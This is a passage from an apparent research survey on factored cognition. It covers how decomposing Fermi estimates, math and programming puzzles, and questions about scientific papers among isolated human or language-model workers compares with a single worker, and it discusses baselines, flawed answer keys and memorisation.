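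The last column gives the error when k people each estimate the whole quantity, with independent errors, and average their answers on the log scale. A tree should have to beat this baseline, because both use the same number of workers. Splitting into two parts only ties with it, and splitting into more parts does worse. To beat it, the error of each factor has to be smaller than d/k, which is 0.2 for four factors.

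But copies of one language model don't make independent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 REALFP questions from 15 open-weight models. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors came from error shared by all its answers to a question. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. When the copies revised their answers after seeing each other's, they nearly stopped disagreeing, but the shared error stayed the same.

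Averaging is therefore a weak baseline for a tree of such models. Whether the tree does better depends on whether the model's errors on the factors are smaller and less alike than its errors on the whole. They may be, because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically around 2 million, and a split can replace one enormous number with several moderate ones. But this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error.

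### Experiments with people

Psychologists and forecasting researchers tested decomposed estimates long before language models existed. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five questions with known answers. About half of each class, chosen at random, got the original questions, and the other half got a list of smaller questions for each. For example, to estimate how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the rolls used per owner and the share of film that was in colour.

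The students took part in three groups, which allowed 13 comparisons. The split version was significantly more accurate in nine and slightly worse in one. Splitting made little or no difference to estimates of the number of families in the United States, which students could already estimate to within a factor of 1.4. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because each half of a group had only about 25 students. For example, the median direct estimate for tobacco was off by a factor of 103 in one group and 9 in another.

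MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question helps only when the quantity is extreme and uncertain. They reanalysed two earlier studies, including the one from 1975, and found large gains on nine questions of that kind but no overall gain on six others. They then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten new questions, which produced 1,078 estimates. Six of the correct answers had at least seven digits, and the other four had at most four. They reported average errors as factors, which the table converts to log errors.

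| Question | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Number of US presidents | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Bank failures in one year | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| Area of the United States | 1.53 | 0.23 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Car accidents per year | 1.97 | 0.27 |
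| Men's trousers made per year | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 1.66 | 0.84 |

Splitting cut the average log error from 1.43 to 0.76 on the six large quantities but raised it from 0.52 to 0.81 on the four small ones. The gains were statistically significant for three of the large quantities. The reported error for car accidents is doubtful. The correct answer was 24.1 million, but another table in the paper shows that a quarter of the split estimates were about 1.2 million or less and a quarter were 63 million or more. Those estimates alone would make the average error at least 0.43, though that would still be a big improvement.

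The question about Argentine immigrants illustrates the variance argument. People disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so nothing offset the errors in the parts. Estimates built from the parts were off by a factor of 47 on average, compared with 5 for direct estimates.

To predict which questions will benefit from splitting, MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking how uncertain people are, for example by how much their direct estimates differ. This is only a rough guide. Direct estimates of bank failures varied more than those of car accidents, yet splitting made the bank failure estimates worse and greatly improved the car accident estimates. At least three-quarters of the direct estimates of car accidents were about 1.5 million or less. These estimates roughly agreed because they were all far too low.

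Asking a language model how sure it is may not help much either. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for ranges that should contain the right answer 99% of the time, and the ranges contained it about 65% of the time. A tree that used such ranges to decide when to stop splitting questions would often stop too early. The experimenter can correct for this by measuring the errors on questions with known answers and widening later ranges to match, which worked well in the paper's tests.

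In both experiments with people, the researchers wrote the decompositions and participants only filled in numbers. Each participant also estimated all the parts, whereas in a tree different workers would estimate them. Using different workers might improve the result, because one person's habit of guessing high would no longer affect every factor. Armstrong and colleagues briefly tested whether people can decompose a question themselves. Eleven students who devised their own decomposition for two questions did worse on both than eleven who received one, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

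### Models that choose their own factors

Ought used its estimation questions to test whether GPT-2 could learn from human examples how to decompose a question. The model had to restate the question in a standard form, name the quantities to estimate and say how to combine them. For the frog question, it had to name the two volumes and give the formula A1 / A2. On questions held back from training, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

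The 15% figure is hard to interpret because a different decomposition can be just as good. Kalyan and colleagues give the example of how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. One can divide the mountain's volume by a truck's, or work out the number of trucks for a smaller mountain and multiply. If the reference solution uses the first method, scoring by how well the steps match counts the second as a failure. It would be fairer to fill in good values for the factors and score the final estimate.

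Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how factors that models chose themselves affected their answers. In the usual condition, the instructions advised breaking the quantity into factors, but the model wrote its answer before its reasoning. In another condition, the model listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them. This removed arithmetic mistakes but raised the average error of teams of three by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a hundredfold rose from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, increased the error further.

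They conclude that the models chose bad factors, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuition. Together with T5's results, this suggests that whether writing out the calculation helps or hurts depends on how good the numbers are. But the models had at most 72 billion parameters and weren't allowed to reason at length, so a current leading model might well do better. A gentler change had already helped. When six of the models were tested with two sets of instructions, the set that explained how to break the quantity into factors and keep track of units reduced the average error from 2.53 to 2.34.

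One bad factor can spoil an otherwise good calculation. In Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), a model estimated what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's production of concrete would fill. Its estimate of the canyon's volume was within about 10%, but it put concrete production at a few billion tonnes, which is roughly the amount of cement used to make the concrete, so its final answer was about six times too low. A worker given only the concrete question could easily make the same mistake, and the worker who combined the answers would have no reason to notice.

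### True values that are estimates too

The answer key for the Grand Canyon question is itself a Fermi estimate. Sentinel divided a range for world cement production by a range for the cement in a cubic metre of concrete, then by the official volume of the canyon. The sources are better than a worker's memory, but the result is still uncertain. Any key for the frog question would be even less reliable, because nobody has counted the frog's cells.

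Answer keys can also be wrong. One science olympiad question printed by Epstein and colleagues asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and its listed answer is 10¹³. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres, and a penny laid in a grid takes up about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, so the answer should be about 3 × 10¹⁴. A worker who got this right would score only about 0.5 under Kalyan and colleagues' formula. These olympiad keys also record only the power of ten, so even an exact estimate can appear almost one order of magnitude too high.

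Few people have a feel for very large numbers, so even large errors are easy to miss. One question from 1975 was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published paper gave it as 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers then repeated the figure without questioning it.

For REALFP, Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key, and flagged 29 of 529. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

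Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing quantities that somebody can count or calculate. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) asks how many marbles, coins or similar objects fit into containers such as a measuring cup, which anyone with the objects can check. The decomposition is the same as for the frog, with an allowance for gaps between the objects. However, there are only 15 questions.

Many other quantities have reliable published figures, but workers can look these up or remember them. All five answers from 1975 came from published reports or the radio station, and anyone with a search engine could now find most of them. REALFP has been public since 2021, and its questions were on websites before that. A model may therefore recall the answer to the root question, or a worker in the tree may recall it and work backwards from it.

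Renda, Ross and Andreas found a good way around this in *OPENESTIMATE*. They filtered large public datasets on jobs, company funding and health by randomly chosen conditions, then calculated averages for the people or companies that remained, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than 10 employees. The answer is exact for the dataset but unlikely to appear in print. Most of the models tested were no more accurate than an average of five randomly drawn cases. Workers must not have access to the dataset. An average salary rarely varies by orders of magnitude, so such questions need a finer score than Kalyan and colleagues'. They may also offer less to decompose than the frog question.

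### Right answers from wrong parts

Even with a perfect answer key, a good final answer doesn't mean that the workers estimated the parts well. If an answer is the product of four estimates whose base-10 log errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, it will be within a factor of two of the truth about 29% of the time, but all four estimates will be that accurate only 9% of the time. At least two-thirds of the good answers therefore include an estimate that is off by more than a factor of two.

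Over many questions these lucky answers matter less, because errors add up as often as they cancel, but they matter a lot to an experimenter who wants to learn from individual trees why decomposition worked or failed. An answer key for each factor the experimenter expected solves this for those factors. If workers choose other factors, someone has to look up the correct values afterwards.

The harder problem is that one worker can usually do the whole estimate. A typical solution in REALFP has only two subquestions, and most of the work is thinking of them and knowing roughly how big things are. A person can do that in a few minutes and a language model in a single reply. Giving each volume in the frog question to a separate worker doesn't achieve anything one worker couldn't. If the tree beats the direct estimate, the experimenter should also compare it with a single worker who writes down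 the same factors and estimates them all.

Fermi problems are a better test when every factor requires research. To estimate the weight of the world's beards, a worker could easily spend 15 minutes finding out how common beards are in one region and another 15 finding out how much a beard weighs. One person with only 15 minutes would have to guess most of the factors, while a tree of workers could research them all. The ceiling would be the answer of someone who had a full day. With language models, the experimenter could limit how many sources each worker may open instead of limiting time.

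## Math word problems, programming puzzles and competition mathematics

A Fermi estimate can at best be close, but most problems in mathematics and programming have one exact answer, so the answer key is easy to make and fairly reliable. People can often check each step of a solution too, and the experimenter can make a problem harder by changing a number. For example, Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs, has a puzzle about counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291 ways, but if the number is 5, there are only six, which anyone can list on paper.

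Listing all the ways to write 100 as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, takes a vast number of easy steps, which a large enough tree of workers could share. Splitting the count into smaller cases is much faster. For example, a sum that uses no number above 40 either contains a 40, with the rest adding up to 60, or uses no number above 39. Repeating this argument for smaller and smaller cases reduces the whole count to about 10,000 additions. But somebody has to think of this method, and dividing up the listing doesn't help anyone do so.

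Other problems are difficult because they contain a step that a worker usually gets wrong, even when it is their only task. Splitting a problem removes the difficulty of having many steps, but it doesn't by itself make a hard step easier or supply a missing idea.

### Puzzles with a few hard moves

The million-move Towers of Hanoi run succeeded because every move was easy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Each model call received the current position and the full strategy, and returned one move. The table gives the share of runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

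| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake. Voting makes accuracy on those moves worse. If a model finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues had stated that their Hanoi method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one.

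Success depended less on the number of moves than on whether one of them was hard. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces per side, in none with 15, and in 96% with 16.

Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard moves by letting the model look ahead. When its votes disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves from both the current and the previous position, and the system took its votes from these longer predictions. A bad move can lead to an obvious contradiction a little later, but a worker that sees only one move can't detect it. The improvement therefore came from making the steps less isolated. But different moves were hard for different models, so a tree that mixes several models might also get past them while keeping its workers isolated.

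### Ten minutes each on Project Euler

Most Project Euler problems require both an idea and a working program. In late 2018, Ought used them for an experiment called Relay. Each participant worked on a problem for 10 minutes and then passed the notes and code to the next. Ought wanted to see what strategies participants would come up with, so it didn't require them to split the problem into subquestions. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of the 40 problems they tried, in 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work.

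The alignment researcher John Wentworth has since cited this result as evidence against factored cognition, but it is hard to interpret because nobody measured how many problems the participants would have solved alone. Four out of 40 might be a small share of what they could do or most of it. Ought noted that skill varied widely and that some participants couldn't have solved the problems even without a time limit.

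Many problems also got too little work. The organisers estimated that a participant working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem, and they expected the relay to be much slower. Problems received seven attempts on average, or 70 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 received fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes, and each new participant spent part of that time reading the problem and the notes.

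Some of the failures are evidence about handing work over. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in 10 minutes. Other problems accumulated pages of notes with no clear next step. Participants made more progress when an earlier participant had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought also found that people needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's work instead of trying to solve the problem themselves, and most had little chance to learn this. A better version of the experiment would first have each participant solve similar problems alone, keep those who can, and let the same team practise together.

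In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested something like a relay with a language model. The model reasoned about competition problems in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, it kept only the question, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000, and continued from there. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained this way did at least as well as the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without forgetting anything.

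So a chain of workers who never see the whole solution can match a worker who does, at least on problems of this length. But the conditions were much easier than Ought's. Each worker was a copy of the one before and had trained for the handover, and about half the text available to it came from its predecessor. It also continued its predecessor's line of thought, while a worker in a tree has to answer a separate question. The result is good evidence that workers can keep reasoning despite frequent interruptions, but it provides little evidence about whether they can divide a problem into independent parts.

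### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI tested whether splitting arithmetic problems into steps helped GPT-3 solve ones that it couldn't do directly. In one task, GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. After seeing ten worked examples, it either gave the answer immediately or rewrote the expression one operation at a time, as (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, then −30. An expression's depth is the minimum number of operations that GPT-3 had to carry out one after another.

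EleutherAI also tried a branching version with functions defined in terms of each other. To find h(1), GPT-3 might need g(4) and g(−2), each of which would need two values of f. It listed the values needed in one query, found them in further queries, and combined them in another. This is much closer to a tree of workers, and the work roughly doubles with each level.

| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Nested, padded | Branching, split | Branching, direct |
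|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The padded condition tested whether the gain came from extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps also gives the model more computation before it answers. EleutherAI added spaces before the equals sign until the direct version was as long as the one with steps. The spaces didn't help, so GPT-3 must have benefited from what it wrote in the steps.

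This control is more important now. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had models answer easy competition problems without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it answered immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect. An experimenter who measures the floor without such padding could underestimate it by six points and attribute the difference to the decomposition tree.

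Accuracy fell quickly with depth even when GPT-3 wrote out the steps. One reason is that it had to copy the rest of the expression at each step. The share of malformed answers, mostly due to unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% at depth 1 to 46% at depth 3. A worker who received only the innermost bracket wouldn't have had to copy the rest.

The branching scores are harder to trust because the example prompts EleutherAI printed contain mistakes. One defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3) but lists f(3) and f(7) as the values needed to compute g(5), when the correct values are f(6) and f(2). If GPT-3 received prompts like this, it was following examples that split the problem incorrectly, and a better prompt might have raised its scores considerably.

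EleutherAI then tested GPT-3 on MathQA, a dataset of word problems with five answer options. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% whether or not it saw worked solutions, while guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI blamed errors in the dataset and gaps in its solutions, which might rely on a fact such as distance equals speed times time without stating it. Unlike the arithmetic task, where one procedure solves every expression, MathQA required GPT-3 to work out what to calculate for each problem, and the examples didn't teach it how.

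### When one model writes out the steps

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 plan its own steps. In their standard method, the model first splits a problem into easier subproblems, following a few worked examples. It then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes all the earlier subproblems and answers. The researchers compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

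| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| Turn long commands into lists of actions (SCAN) | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Questions about football reports (DROP) | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| Other numerical questions about texts (DROP) | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 60.9% | 62.4% |

The gains were largest on tasks with the most obvious division into steps. A list of 12 words can only be extended one word at a time, and the wording of a SCAN command such as "look opposite right thrice after walk" shows how to divide it. GSM8K problems don't divide as obviously, and the method gained only 1.5 points on them overall. It raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps but slightly lowered it on those with two.

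When Zhou and colleagues wrote the decomposition themselves, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They compare this with people, who have essentially solved a problem once they have broken it into parts they can solve. This makes GSM8K a better test of finding a decomposition than the other tasks in the table, as long as the worker can't already solve the problems alone.

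None of this is factored cognition in Ought's sense, because the model's input always includes the original problem and all its work so far. For GSM8K, the model even wrote the plan and the solution in a single reply. In the worked example, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the subquestions are how many apples Anna has and how many they have together. A worker who received only "How many apples do they have together?" couldn't answer it. Somebody would have to wait for the first answer and then ask how many apples two people have together if one has 5 and the other has 7.

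A model with the whole problem and its earlier steps in context can also go back and correct a step or change its plan. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore best treated as a baseline to compare with the tree. If a single model that writes out its reasoning does as well as the tree with the same total amount of text, isolating the workers has not helped.

### Setting a floor when models can solve the problems

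The strongest models now do so well on problems with known answers that factored cognition has little room to improve their results. Systems from two Chinese companies scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores that year. In 2025, the systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the 2026 contest, says that an investor gave the problems to four leading models and all four scored 42. AI has also solved famous open problems.

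Another weakness of older problem sets is that models may have memorised the answers. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of the problems in MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, without writing any reasoning. The same was true of past papers from two American contests, the AMC and the AIME. It did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Experimenters can easily run the same check, and should look for other problems if a worker's accuracy doesn't fall as problems get harder for people.

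An experiment that needs a low baseline score can use a weak model or restrict a strong one, for example by forbidding written reasoning. On Greenblatt's 907 easier problems, most of which he collected from school contests, Opus 4.5 scored 91% with written reasoning and at best 51% without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this measurement to 43 test sets and reports a model's limit as the time a person typically needs for a task the model gets right half the time. An experimenter could use this figure to choose problems that are somewhat too hard for one worker.

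The restriction is hard to enforce in a tree, however, because subquestions and answers are also written reasoning. A worker who may ask 20 subquestions can use them to reason in writing. The experimenter would have to limit the tree's total text and give a single model the same limit.

Whether such an experiment still tests factored cognition depends on why the worker fails. A strong model with a tight limit knows the standard methods but lacks room to apply them. It will probably split the problem well because it already knows how the solution goes, so a success mostly confirms that many short steps can replace one long one. A small model may fail because it doesn't know what to do. If a tree of small models solved problems that none of them could solve alone with ample room to write, that would be better evidence that splitting can supply something the workers lack. But the tree may also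 fail just because small models make mistakes on steps that a better worker would find easy.

New contest problems are the best material for either kind of worker, since nobody can have memorised the solutions. The experimenter could run the tree with several models of increasing strength and see whether the tree keeps its advantage over a single worker. If the advantage disappeared as the models improved, that would suggest the tree had only made up for the weaker models' unreliability.

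Alternatively, the experimenter could keep the strongest models as workers and give them problems that nobody has solved. A success would be impressive if a single model with the same resources had failed. A failure would be as hard to interpret as Relay's, because nobody would know whether any worker could have solved the problem with unlimited time.

### Right answers and valid proofs

A proof can be checked even when the problem is unsolved and has no answer key. Checking proofs is also a stricter test on solved problems, because a wrong argument can still lead to the correct final answer. One of EleutherAI's worked examples calculates 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 = 76. The final answer is correct, but both products are wrong and 35 + 38 is 73.

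As with Fermi estimates, the final answer can be right even when parts of the tree are wrong. Scoring only final answers is still useful for comparing conditions over hundreds of problems because it takes almost no effort, but the experimenter should also read a sample of the solutions in full.

Olympiads require complete arguments, which experts grade. Grading an argument takes far longer than comparing two numbers, and graders can overlook a gap. Dividing the grading among isolated workers has the same weakness as Ought's film-review trees, in which wrongly rejecting one step was enough to make a valid argument fail. Workers also need to know which earlier results a step may use, and proofs written for people often leave this out.

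A proof in Lean avoids these errors because Lean checks every step and how the steps fit together. Such proofs also suit a tree of workers. One worker can state several lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) and show that they imply the theorem, while others prove the lemmas separately. A careless or dishonest worker can waste the others' time but can't get a false lemma accepted.

But Lean checks only the statement it receives. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person who translates it into Lean forgets to require that the second number be prime, the statement becomes trivial, because every even number above 2 is 2 plus another whole number. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, and the experiment would wrongly record that the tree had proved the conjecture.

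People who know the mathematics therefore have to check the root statement and the definitions it relies on, but they don't have to check the lemmas in the same way. If a worker states a lemma badly, other workers may fail to prove it or find that it doesn't help. If Lean accepts the complete proof, though, the root statement holds even if a lemma doesn't say what the worker intended. The effort of checking depends on the length of the question and its definitions, not on the size of the tree.

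## Questions about scientific papers

People who review medical evidence answer the same questions about trial after trial, such as who received which treatment and how many participants dropped out. Experimenters can borrow these questions. Papers take a long time to read carefully, and a trained reader can answer the questions and mark the passages that support each answer. The marked passages are especially useful for studying decomposition because experimenters can check whether the search found the right passages, as well as whether the final answer is correct.

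Ought started working on questions about papers through Elicit, which by 2022 had become an assistant for reading research. Elicit's users wanted to know how far they could trust a trial, which depends partly on whether the trial used a placebo. A placebo imitates the treatment without its active ingredient, so participants can't tell which group they are in.

### From a paper to its paragraphs and back

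Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, split the task of describing a trial's placebo into two questions, "Was there a placebo?" and "What was it?", and had a language model answer each. One of their examples is a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

1. The model compares paragraphs two at a time to find those that best describe the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments. From these paragraphs it lists two arms, azithromycin and placebo.
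2. It searches again for the best paragraphs about each arm and describes it. Asked whether either arm looks like a placebo, it answers yes. Asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, it also answers yes. A placebo that people can recognise doesn't count, so this branch returns "unclear".
3. In a separate branch, the model reads every paragraph on its own and answers whether it shows that the trial used a placebo. One paragraph describes the placebo as the liquid that normally carries the drug, in identical bottles, so the answer for that paragraph is yes.
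4. A fixed rule combines these answers. If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the result is no. Otherwise, a single yes is enough.
5. The program combines the two branches and returns yes.
6. To describe the placebo, the model ranks the paragraphs once more and writes an answer from the best ones: the liquid without the antibiotic, bottled and labelled identically.

The first branch made a mistake in step 2, since participants can't tell identical bottles apart. It made a similar mistake whenever it found a likely placebo, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking about each paragraph separately.

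### Repairing one step at a time

Reppert and colleagues developed this tree through a cycle they call iterated decomposition. They ran a simple decomposition on papers with known answers, searched a record of every model call for the step that had failed, split or replaced that step, and ran the decomposition again.

In the first version, a small ranking model chose one paragraph, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, answered from it. This version missed 14 of 20 placebos, each time because the ranking model hadn't chosen the paragraph that stated most clearly that there was a placebo, so the final version asks about every paragraph.

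The second task was to list a paper's experiments and the arms of each, and then to describe adherence, meaning how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment. The papers gave adherence information for 56 of 135 arms, and the first version missed it for 51 of those 56, again because it was in another paragraph. Reppert and colleagues replaced the ranking model with a program that measured how likely text-davinci-002 was to reply that each paragraph didn't mention the answer, and kept the paragraphs for which this reply was unlikely. They then added examples of experts' answers to show the model how much detail to give.

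They tried the resulting method on a third task, 100 questions from Qasper, a collection about papers on natural language processing (NLP).

| Task | Answers scored | First version | Final version | A simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% | 94%, keywords |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% | 10%, keywords |
| Which experiments? | 50 | 40% | 70% | – |
| Which arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% | – |
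| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53% | 70% | 59%, always "not mentioned" |
| Qasper | 100 | 38% | 69% | – |

The keyword rule first looks for terms such as "open-label" (meaning everyone knows who gets which treatment), then for "placebo". It answered only two fewer of the 48 placebo questions correctly than the final decomposition did. For adherence, always answering "not mentioned" would have beaten the first version, because the papers gave no adherence information for 79 of the 135 arms.

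Describing the placebo is the best test of decomposition here, because keywords don't help. When the model received as much of the paper as fitted into a single prompt, it described 30% of the placebos correctly, which is a fair estimate of the floor. The ceiling is probably near 100%, because human raters agreed strongly on this task. With decomposition, the model described 65% correctly, about halfway between the floor and the ceiling, but with only 20 placebos the improvement could be chance (p = 0.06).

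People also designed almost the entire decomposition. The developers could read whole papers, see the correct answers and try again as often as they liked. Ought had doubted that a worker with 15 minutes could learn from failure in this way. Iterated decomposition avoids this problem by having the developers do the learning outside the tree. The results are therefore evidence that people with feedback can find a useful decomposition, but not that isolated workers can.

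### Did they test on new papers?

Reppert and colleagues describe their test papers as held out, and they got the idea for the placebo decomposition from a separate set of papers. But the failures they cite as reasons for their refinements seem to come from the test papers. The counts of wrong answers, 14 out of 48 for the placebo question and 64 out of 135 for adherence, match those for the test papers. They may have counted these failures only after making the refinements. If they studied them while choosing what to fix, the final scores are too high.

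They also compared seven versions on the trial papers in the second task and reported the best one. This matters less, because the same version did best on experiments, arms and adherence, which is unlikely to be luck. The p-value of 0.006 for adherence is too low partly because, as they acknowledge, the test treats all 135 answers as independent, although arms of the same trial share a paper.

Qasper is the cleanest of the three tests because the method was developed on medical trials and still worked in a different field. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%. Adding example answers raised it to 69%, but that gain has little to do with splitting the question.

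Reppert and colleagues counted a Qasper answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. The collection's official score measures word overlap, so "true" scores zero when the expert's answer is "yes". By that score, results improved from 15 to 32 out of 100. *ScholarStack* (2026) still uses the official score, which makes it hard to tell how many answers are right. Judging by meaning is better, but the judge shouldn't know which version produced an answer.

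### How experts build the key, and how often they disagree

For the trial papers, two workers from a data-labelling platform each wrote an answer, and an Ought employee decided on the final one, usually after making substantial changes. Ought also corrected errors in the answer key that it noticed during scoring, but this tends to miss errors that the system also makes.

Qasper's answer key took more people to produce. For *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021), 25 people wrote questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, so they didn't know the answers. Another 51 people read the papers, answered the questions and marked the evidence. All of them read NLP papers regularly. Dasigi and colleagues paid them an average of $25 an hour, rather than paying by the question, so that nobody would rush. The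 dataset has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers.

Annotators marked about 10% of the questions as unanswerable. When several people answered the same question, they agreed 90% of the time on whether the paper contained an answer. Their answers were less reliable. Dasigi and colleagues checked 273 answers to 100 questions and judged only 76% correct, although 98 of the questions had at least one correct answer. The official score is based on whichever reference answer best matches the response. A worker who is right therefore isn't penalized when one annotator was wrong, but a worker can also score well by repeating an annotator's mistake. For a small experiment, it would be better to have another expert settle each disagreement.

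A paper's authors usually know it best. *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) took questions from peer reviews and asked each paper's authors to answer them from the published version. The authors worked for free, but the project obtained answers to only 579 of 12,546 questions. Of those 579 questions, 112 were unanswerable from the paper, which can happen when authors reply to a reviewer without adding the explanation to the paper. Questions usually had only one answer each, so nobody can calculate how often experts would disagree. Authors also know things they didn't write down. Among the 80 lowest-scoring answers from GPT-3.5, ten were to questions where the marked passages didn't support the author's own answer, and 35 were actually correct.

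In *ELAIPBench*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) used bonuses to get difficult questions about AI papers. Twenty researchers took part. Each writer chose a paper they knew well and wrote multiple-choice questions that three small language models got wrong. A second researcher had to reach the writer's answer from the supporting excerpts, and 38% of the questions failed this check at first. A third then tried to answer the questions using only the paper. The 403 questions took six months and cost about $7,000, or $17 each.

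The third group of researchers answered 85 questions correctly within 20 minutes and another 109 after more than 20 minutes, and got the other 209 wrong. By this breakdown, their accuracy was 21% within 20 minutes and 48% overall, though Dai and colleagues describe the 48% as accuracy within 20 minutes. GPT-5 correctly answered 154 of the 194 questions that the researchers got right, but only two of the 209 that they got wrong. No model got more than two of those 209 right, which is probably worse than blind guessing. Either the wrong options mislead both experts and models, or many of the keyed answers are wrong. The check with excerpts is some evidence for the key, but the writer had chosen the excerpts. New readers should therefore recheck the key before an experimenter uses these questions.

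### How much of the difficulty is search?

Judging by Ought's adherence task, much of the error comes from failing to find the right passages. When Reppert and colleagues gave the first version of the system the correct passages, its accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Perfect search alone would therefore have beaten the finished system, which reached 70%.

Dasigi and colleagues found something similar for questions whose answer was a phrase from the paper. Given the marked passages, their best model scored 67 on word overlap, compared with 59 for people who had the whole paper. But when someone had to put the answer into new words, the model scored only 29, compared with 40 for people, so those questions evidently required more than finding the right passages.

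Counts of supporting paragraphs are another rough guide. Dasigi and colleagues report that among Qasper questions with evidence in the text, 55.5% have evidence in more than one paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) puts the share at 43% after removing some questions, such as those with purely numerical answers. In PeerQA, 30% of questions have evidence in separate places. Experts wrote the questions for *SciEGQA* (2025) so that about 50% need one region of a page, 30% need several regions of the same page, and 20% need several pages.

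A question that draws on several paragraphs doesn't always require someone to combine ideas. If a paper introduces two datasets in one section and a third in another, workers can list the datasets they find and somebody can merge the lists. Another Qasper question is about a paper's baselines, the simpler methods used for comparison. One section explains that the documents in the dataset are already ranked, and another describes baselines that choose from this ranking. A worker who has only the second section won't know what the baselines choose from.

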